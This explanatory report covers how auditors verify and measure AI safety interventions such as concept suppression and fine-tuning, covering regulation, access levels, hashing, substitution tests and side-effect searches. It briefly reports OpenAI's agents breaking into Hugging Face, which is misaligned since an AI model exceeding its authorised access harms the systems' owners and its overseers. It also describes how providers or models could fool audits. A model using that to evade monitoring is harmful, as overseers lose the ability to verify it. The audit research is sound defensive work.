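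In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would follow "in the near future". Such a request collects views but doesn't impose rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out in June. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's briefing of 9 July, still describes the request as planned, and the OCC apparently had not issued it by early December.

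In November the OCC (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its current term for AI, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, the umbrella group for state regulators has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies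 supervise about 79% of US banks.

The British and Canadian texts have a wider scope. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a chatbot could qualify. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 covers insurers as well as banks and expressly includes AI and machine learning.

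### A chatbot with a concept filter

Suppose a vendor offers a bank a website chatbot with a "concept filter" against unsuitable financial advice. The vendor says the filter suppresses the model's concept of investment recommendations. The bank decides to follow SR 26-2 voluntarily and appoints a validator who had no part in choosing the product.

The validator might see a problem with the filter's design before running any tests. Whether advice is suitable depends on the customer. Buying shares may be reasonable for a 30-year-old with a steady income and a bad idea for a retiree who needs the money next year, even if the chatbot gives them identical answers. Suppressing investment recommendations in general would block the good advice along with the bad. If the bank wants the chatbot to give suitable recommendations, the filter has the wrong design even if it works as described.

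If the bank is content with a chatbot that makes no recommendations at all, the validator can continue. For conceptual soundness, they would ask for:

- the vendor's definition of an investment recommendation, to compare with the bank's own;
- the texts and method the vendor used to find the concept, the layer and strength of the suppression, and the rule that triggers it;
- the concept's scores on several hundred of the bank's own customer questions, including factual ones such as "What is an index fund?";
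- all the vendor's development tests, including the failures;
- a comparison with the same chatbot without the filter, and with one that simply has a written instruction not to recommend investments.

For outcomes analysis, the validator would ask for:

- a sample of conversations from a limited pilot, which qualified advisers would read without knowing whether the filter was on;
- a limit on unsuitable answers that the bank sets before the pilot;
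- the share of harmless questions that the chatbot refused;
- customer complaints, and any cases in which a customer acted on a bad answer.

If the bank's limit were 5 unsuitable answers per 1,000 conversations and the advisers found 12 in a random sample of 1,000, the excess would probably not be due to chance. The bank would have grounds to reject the filter or demand changes, even if the vendor's tests had gone well.

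For ongoing monitoring, the validator would ask for:

- advance notice of any change to the model, the concept direction or the strength;
- a fixed set of questions to rerun after each change, plus a fresh sample of real conversations every month;
- a log showing when the filter was active;
- new tests whenever the bank adds a product, such as a cryptocurrency account;
- a plan for switching to scripted answers if the chatbot exceeds the limit.

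If the vendor had used fine-tuning instead, most of the requests under outcomes analysis and monitoring would stay the same. Under conceptual soundness, the validator would ask for the training examples, the instructions given to the people who wrote them, and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

If the vendor refused to reveal the direction, layer and strength, the bank could still run the pilot. It might find that the chatbot gives unsuitable advice rarely enough for its purposes, but it could not conclude that suppressing the concept was the reason. The bank could still reasonably use the chatbot if it limited use to the kinds of questions it had tested and did not present the vendor's explanation to examiners as established fact.

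## Getting access and confirming that the audited system is the one in use

The bank could ask its vendor for a log showing when the filter was active, but it would have to trust that the log is accurate. An auditor checking that an intervention is in place needs stronger evidence that customers get the system being tested. How strong that evidence can be depends on what the developer lets the auditor see.

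### What each level of access allows

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as output probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists another type, "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.

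Researchers define levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and pipeline as part of white-box access, so two auditors could both claim white-box access when only one saw any training examples. An audit report is clearer if it lists what the auditor received.

| What the auditor gets | Concept-level intervention | Fine-tuning |
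|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the live system refuses as often as the developer says, but not whether suppression or something else causes the refusals | The same, but not whether the new weights or something else causes the refusals |
| Output probabilities | Small shifts towards refusal that sampled answers would hide; any predicted logit change | Small differences between the old and new versions, even when both refuse |
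| Activations | Whether the amount of the concept has the stated value, such as zero | Whether the internal state differs from that of the old version, with no stated value to compare it with |
| Weights | The model's behaviour with the intervention on and off, but not whether the server applies it | Whether the audited file matches the served one; the behaviour of both versions |
| The right to fine-tune | Whether the intervention still works after further training | Whether a little further training undoes the effect |
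| Training records | The texts and method behind the direction, and any later changes to it | The examples, the recipe and the intermediate versions of the model |

How much deeper access helps depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, their size and the number of queries. In one experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input, and the networks had to spot the swaps. The score was the chance that a network would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the classifier's logit added 0.08, its last hidden layer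 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. A language model's text contains much more information about the input than a yes or no, so black-box auditors of a chatbot should do better.

Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Networks given access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 average for networks given 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers. But the benefit of access did not extend to every type of lie. With full access and the most data, networks averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training but only 0.67 on new types, and more access made the results worse for one of the new types.

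Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better founded than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares reports on 60 cases, written with and without interpretability evidence, and includes a control that pairs the evidence with the wrong case. The paper explicitly does not claim that white-box access improves audits in general.

Auditors need time and background information too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately from access to the model, and notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

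### Evidence about the server and evidence about the weights

Suppose an auditor receives a copy of a model's weights and confirms that it matches the file on the developer's servers. For fine-tuning, this is most of the evidence needed to show that the intervention is in use, though the auditor still has to confirm that the servers load that file and that no customers get an older one. For a concept-level intervention that doesn't change the weights, the match doesn't show whether the intervention is in use.

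The auditor therefore needs evidence about the serving software, including the file that holds the direction, the layer and strength, the code that applies them, the rule that triggers the intervention, and every route by which a request can reach the model. A configuration file alone is weak evidence because it may list a suppression that the code never carries out, for instance because an update renamed the layers.

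Live activations provide a more direct check. In the earlier worked example, suppression reduced the amount of the weapons concept from 2 to 0. An auditor who can read the activation from the live server immediately after that step can repeat the calculation. If the result is still 2, the suppression isn't running. A dishonest developer could send invented activations, but Goyal and colleagues consider it harder to fake consistent activations across many layers than to fake an output. An auditor with a copy of the weights could also run the same prompt on it and compare the activations.

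Developers can make some suppression permanent by removing the suppressed direction from every set of weights that writes to the activations. This changes the weights, so the auditor needs the same evidence as for fine-tuning.

Checking one server isn't enough if the company runs many versions of the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier version made for one customer. They use "configuration drift" for changes to the setup around an unchanged model, such as a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a looser filter, or different rules for which model answers a request. Any of these could weaken a safety intervention without changing the weights or the concept direction.

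### Checking which model is running

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. If the hash of the file on a production server matches the hash of the audited file, the two are identical for all practical purposes. For a concept-level intervention, the auditor would also hash the direction, the settings and the serving code. A developer can publish these hashes without revealing the contents, but should add a long random string to any short settings file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash every plausible combination of layer and strength until one matched.

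Hashing is a mature technique and takes very little compute, but a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show that the server is using it. Storing the same weights at lower numerical precision also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception. For models that customers reach only over the internet, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) identifies a need for ways to distribute and verify hashes and for open-source components in the serving software.

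Statistical comparison of outputs works on the live service. TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test of this kind, *API-TAIL* (2026), to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. For a whole reply,

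z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √variance

If a reply has a total surprisal of 84, and the expected total under the model is 60 with a variance of 36, then z = (84 − 60)/√36 = 4. The test counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. Honest companies set the randomness of their output differently, so the test first adjusts for that across the whole batch. It sets the threshold by running the genuine model under a range of legitimate settings.

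On 26 services that TokenRhythm treated as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in fees. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test caught none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests.

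That failure matters for safety interventions, because a model before and after safety fine-tuning may be even more alike than two successive releases. Suppression that acts only on weapons requests would be harder still to notice, since replies to ordinary prompts wouldn't change. An auditor would do better to send prompts on the target topic and calculate how likely each reply is under two local copies of the model, one with the intervention and one without. If each reply is 1.5 times as likely under the copy with the intervention, ten independent replies favour that copy by about 58 to 1. The auditor can send the prompts from ordinary customer accounts, which makes it harder for the developer to give the auditor special treatment.

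*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded in 2025 that no software-based method worked reliably against a provider determined to cheat. Providers could recognise known test prompts, and they could weaken the statistical tests by randomly mixing in responses from a substitute model. *API-TAIL* detects mixing much better than the older tests in its main comparison, which caught none of the 10% substitutions, but it doesn't solve the problem of providers recognising the auditor. As of 2026, these tests cost little to run and are usable when the auditor has the model's weights, but auditors can't yet rely on them to distinguish closely related versions of a model.

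Secure hardware can connect a hash to the software that is running. A protected area of the processor records hashes of the code and weights as they load, then signs the record with a key built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hashes with those from the audit. For an intervention that suppresses a concept inside the model, the record also has to include the direction being suppressed and the settings, because otherwise the record would look the same with suppression switched off. The auditor also has to confirm that customers' requests go to the protected machines.

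*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* rates secure enclaves as the most robust option against software-level substitution, provided the company has the right hardware and agrees to take part. Their use in audits was still at the pilot stage at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of NVIDIA H100 enclaves by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial had covered only small systems that weren't in production.

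The company could attach to an answer a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced it, without revealing the weights. For a run-time intervention, the proof would also have to cover the suppression step. This method would require less trust in hardware, but producing the proofs takes a great deal of computation. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that secure enclaves and these proofs probably had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could use them reliably at scale. Proofs are the least mature of the four methods, and an auditor in 2026 shouldn't expect one for each answer from a large commercial chatbot.

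### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels apply to audits of whole companies, so they cover much more than one intervention. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. The sample conclusions here are paraphrases.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | Sample conclusion |
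|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, safety classifiers on or off, some internal information | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews, all safeguards removable | We reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. |
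| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | We can see all major training runs, and computing records show none above the agreed size that we didn't know about. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Weights, data and deployed settings, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat. |

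An AAL-1 audit can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures in safeguards. The auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they can't detect undisclosed systems or differences between the company's documents and what staff do. At AAL-2, they can find negligence, selective reporting of good results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined. They can still miss problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud.

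AAL-3 should detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, but not hardware tampering before delivery or deception that compromises the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 should catch deliberate deception, including even small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards. The remaining risks are evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

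The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for presence, because at AAL-2 auditors start to verify that the system they examine is the one in use. An AAL-1 report may contain good evidence about behaviour but still depend on the developer's word about which system customers get.

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026 with enough investment. They considered AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they were very uncertain about both. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

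Outside investigators' access has been uneven in recent practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

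Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

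Four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but the access may not be deep enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access in the pilot appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

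### Secrecy and security

Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its safety classifiers learn how to get around the safeguards, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors.

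The usual reply is that auditors can examine material without taking it away. They can run analyses through a controlled interface, use temporary accounts, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues compare this to company mergers, where a small team reads the other side's secrets in a "clean room". This reply is convincing for presence, because the auditor mainly needs to confirm that two things match. A developer could keep the concept direction on its own computers and let the auditor calculate its hash there.

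Outsiders who want to judge the evidence for themselves may need information that developers keep secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge risk. For a concept-level intervention, the overlap is nearly complete, because the direction, layer and strength are both the developer's secrets and the main evidence of what the developer did.

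Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, even though both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Another measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. That conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that companies not be able to observe the tests, since they could then prepare for them. Checking what evaluators take out of the building would protect secrets with less risk to the audit.

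### How to report a refusal

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite international and PCAOB auditing standards as precedents. Those standards prescribe a milder response. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only after finding that the accounts are materially wrong.

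The milder treatment seems right for presence, because a developer may have a commercial reason for hiding its serving configuration. The auditor should report "presence not established" and explain why. For example, the auditor might write that they sent 500 weapons requests from customer accounts and the answers were consistent with the intervention, but the company refused to show the configuration. If the outside tests had suggested that the intervention was missing, the refusal would be a further reason for suspicion.

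Auditors can only report a refusal if their contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. An auditor should negotiate these rights before starting, while it can still turn the job down.

### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certification to state the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system. They also want it to lapse or lose status after a material change. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material, so the auditor and the developer should define this in advance.

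It is sensible to re-test either kind of intervention after a serious incident or a change to the weights, numerical precision, system prompt, filters, tools or routing between models. A concept-level intervention also needs a re-test after any change to the direction, layer, strength or triggering rule, and after an upgrade of the serving software. An automatic program could first compare hashes every day and alert the auditor to any change, and the auditor could then decide which tests of behaviour to repeat. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and continuous monitoring for settings that change quickly. A finding should also expire on a fixed date, in case the monitoring misses a change.

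### Laws that call for audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act also contains detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

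The audit duty applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that these laws cover effectively any major developer in the world, because users in those states can access its models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Some members of Congress have proposed federal audit requirements.

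Disclosure duties alone leave large gaps. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the law defines critical incidents narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

The Illinois audits check compliance, which doesn't necessarily show that a safety intervention works. If a developer's published framework relies on suppressing a weapons concept, the auditor has a good reason to check that the suppression is running, but might only confirm that the company followed its written procedures. The audits are also yearly. If an auditor checked a filter in January 2028 and the company weakened it in March, the auditor might not learn of it until the next audit, unless they had arranged to be told about changes.

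## Measuring whether behaviour changed, and what else changed

Once an auditor knows that an intervention is running, they can test its effect and specificity by sending the same prompts to the model with and without it and comparing the answers. The same tests work whether the developer suppressed a concept or fine-tuned the model, because effect and specificity are both about the model's answers. The hard parts are choosing the prompts, judging the answers, and working out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

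### Baselines and fresh prompts

The two versions of the model being compared should differ only in the intervention. This is easy with a concept-level intervention, since the auditor can set its strength to zero and leave everything else alone. It is harder with fine-tuning, because any further training can change how a model behaves. It therefore helps to compare the fine-tuned model with both the model from before the training and a copy that had the same amount of training on examples unrelated to safety. If harmful answers fall by 20 points in the safety-trained model and by 15 points in the copy, the safety examples account for about 5 points of the drop.

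The corresponding control for suppression is a random direction of the same strength. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used concept directions to raise and lower the rate at which models make harmful calls to software tools, such as a program that filters job applicants. In the larger models they tested, random directions changed the rate by at most 1.63 percentage points, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to produce a large change. A second control, a direction built from shuffled labels, revealed a problem that an auditor using only random directions would have missed. On Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the shuffled-label direction raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the direction under test.

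The prompts should be new to the developer. Developers usually try several layers and strengths and keep the best result, which is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true rate of 29% harmful answers, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 prompts. The best of the 20 will typically show about 21%, but on fresh prompts it would show about 29%. *AxBench* guards against this by choosing the strength on half of its prompts and scoring on the other half. Bonás and colleagues also keep related requests and their translations together, so that a reworded version of a prompt used to build the direction can't appear in the final test.

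### How many prompts are enough

Guide Labs reported 29% harmful answers without saying how many prompts it used. If the test found 29 in 100, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula for the 95% interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 29 in 100 it gives about 21% to 39%. For 290 in 1,000 it gives about 26% to 32%. Ten times as many prompts make the interval only about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of n.

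Developers usually claim a reduction, so the auditor also needs an interval for the difference. With 80 harmful answers in one sample of 100 and 29 in another, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.29 × 0.71/100) ≈ 0.060

and the interval is 51 points plus or minus 12. A hundred prompts are therefore plenty to establish a fall that large. They are far too few for a fall from 10% to 5%, where the interval is 5 points plus or minus 7. Using the same prompts for both versions usually narrows the interval, because a difficult prompt tends to be difficult for both.

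A test with no failures is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 1%. On a service that gets a million requests about weapons a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and even those wouldn't show that the behaviour is robust to attack.

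The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. In one of the preliminary tests for *PRISM*, the model Qwen3.5-9B made no consequential tool calls in 340 responses, which would suggest a rate below 0.9% if the responses were independent. But they came from 17 scenarios, each tried four times in each of five languages. On the final set of scenarios, the model made harmful calls in 19 of 800 responses, or 2.4%.

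A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how strongly those answers resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose an auditor asks 48 questions in 20 different wordings each, giving 960 answers. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 960 answers carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. A developer can correctly report 960 tests, but should calculate the confidence interval as if there were about 91.

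### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so most researchers have another AI model judge them. Bonás and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They count a response as harmful if it contains a valid tool call that changes something and advances the harmful request, even if the model also refuses in the text, because models sometimes do both.

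The intervention below was meant to reduce harmful calls. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judged every Llama-3.1-70B response containing a call that might qualify. Of 3,200 responses, 952 contained such a call, and the two judges disagreed on 561 of those (59%).

| Judge | Harmful without the intervention | Harmful with it | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 429 of 800 (53.6%) | 120 of 800 (15.0%) | 38.6 | 72% |
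| Grok 4.5 | 146 of 800 (18.3%) | 47 of 800 (5.9%) | 12.4 | 68% |

The two judges' absolute rates of harmful calls differ by a factor of about three, but both show a fall of roughly 70%. The relative reduction is therefore much better supported than any claim about how many harmful calls remain. A bank that allowed a harmful-call rate of at most 10% would accept the model if Grok were the judge and reject it if Claude were. Disagreement between the judges also varied by model, and was only 9% in a smaller sample from Ministral-3-8B.

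Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so there is no way to tell from the figures which judge was closer to the truth. An auditor can find out by having people label a random sample, without telling them which answers came from the modified model. Suppose the AI judge catches 90% of the answers that people call harmful and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the observed rate is q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.1)/0.8. An observed rate of 29% then implies a true rate of about 24%. The auditor should estimate the judge's errors separately for each version of the model, because an intervention that changes the style of the answers may also change how often the judge gets them wrong.

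AI judges sometimes refuse to assess sensitive material, and the answers they won't assess are likely to be among the worst. Bonás and colleagues record these cases as missing instead of counting them as safe.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so a small increase in wrong refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. Cutting the rate of harmful answers to those requests from 80% to 29% prevents 51 harmful answers. If refusals of harmless requests also rise from 1% to 3%, the service wrongly refuses about 2,000 more requests. That trade may be worthwhile if the 51 answers were about nerve agents but not if they were about picking locks.

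The auditor needs two sets of harmless prompts. One should be a random sample of what people ask the service, to estimate how much the intervention harms ordinary use. The other should contain prompts that share words with dangerous requests, such as "How do I make a bath bomb?" or "What's the best lens to shoot a wedding?" A model that does well on the random sample can still do badly on these.

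Researchers increasingly check what else an intervention changes. Bonás and colleagues ran their interventions on 914 ordinary tool-use tasks and found that accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points. The tasks were all in English, although the interventions were meant to work in several languages, so the effect on accuracy in Hindi, for example, is unknown.

Developers often report that a side effect was "not statistically significant", which is weak evidence of specificity when the test is small. If refusals of harmless requests go from 3 in 100 to 5 in 100, the confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no change and a large increase. To support a claim that little else changed, the whole interval should lie inside a margin that the auditor chose beforehand. Bonás and colleagues tried a 7-point margin for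 a different comparison, but they added it after seeing the main results and rightly call that analysis exploratory.

### Side effects that nobody planned to measure

Some side effects are not on any standard list. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) edited sparse-autoencoder entries associated with harmful and harmless answers. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, they removed entries associated with harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm entries with Chinese ones. Harmful answers fell by 4 points, a modest success, but the share of lines in Vietnamese also fell by 0.613 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vietnamese users would often have got answers in another language, which could not be seen from a harmfulness score alone.

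Swapping in Chinese entries was an unusual edit and likely to affect the language, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar also saw substantial language loss in Llama and Qwen when they only suppressed the harm entries for Hindi. The same edit left Gemma's Hindi largely intact. They could predict the loss from how similar the directions for harm and language were. When they chose safety entries unrelated to language in the Vietnamese experiment, the model kept its Vietnamese, but the relative fall in harmful answers shrank from 20.4% to 12.4%.

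An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can search for differences automatically. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that needs only the answers of the two versions, so it can be used for either kind of intervention:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and collect answers to the same prompts from both versions.
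2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and have it write a hypothesis about how they differ.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and an answer to a prompt that the first one never saw. Without knowing which version wrote the answer, it scores how well the answer fits the description of each.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would, after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

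The correction is needed because testing 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false alarms even if nothing had changed. The method ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/135, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. This limits the expected share of false findings to about 5%.

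To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model 36 hidden personas, one at a time, and the method recovered the persona in every run. They then tried it on three real interventions, using 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. They confirmed an average of 108 differences after one model had learned from another's reasoning, 41 after an edit to ten facts, and none after an attempt to make a model unlearn Harry Potter.

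One of the ten facts in the factual edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the USSR. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A benchmark of yes-or-no personality questions had shown almost no change. The Harry Potter model showed no apparent side effects on personality prompts, but it gave vaguer and less accurate answers when asked to complete facts about people and things.

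The search costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so price is no reason to skip it. But it finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out, and it can miss rare failures. A confirmed hypothesis helps tell the two versions apart, but parts of it may be wrong, so an auditor should follow it up with a targeted test.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and reports that these effects can be forecast before the steering is applied. Such forecasts may help auditors test for the most likely side effects first, but auditors still have to run the tests.

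### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The bank's validator asked for a comparison between the concept filter and a plain written instruction. Researchers have tested steering in the same way.

*AxBench* made this comparison in 2025 with 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (R) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

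overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes it zero. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores zero overall.

Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. Difference-of-means steering reached 0.239, and sparse autoencoders reached 0.165. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. It scored 0.676, close to prompting's average of about 0.71 on that model. Difference of means steered poorly but was among the best methods for detecting concepts. A developer who shows that a direction accurately detects talk of weapons has therefore not shown that suppressing that direction will prevent such talk.

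In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion on four models. Interventions on internal features often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *AxBench* attributed the weak results for sparse autoencoders partly to poor automatic labels, and *Steering LLMs?* reports better results for them on material from Stack Exchange forums. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied how a prompt changes a model's activations and trained a simpler intervention, PSR, to imitate that change.

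The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and false refusals, among others. A version of PSR expressed the concept better than prompting did, but every steering method that beat prompting had a larger average side effect than prompting. The figures below are for the smaller model and English prompts, on the same scales from 0 to 2.

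| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

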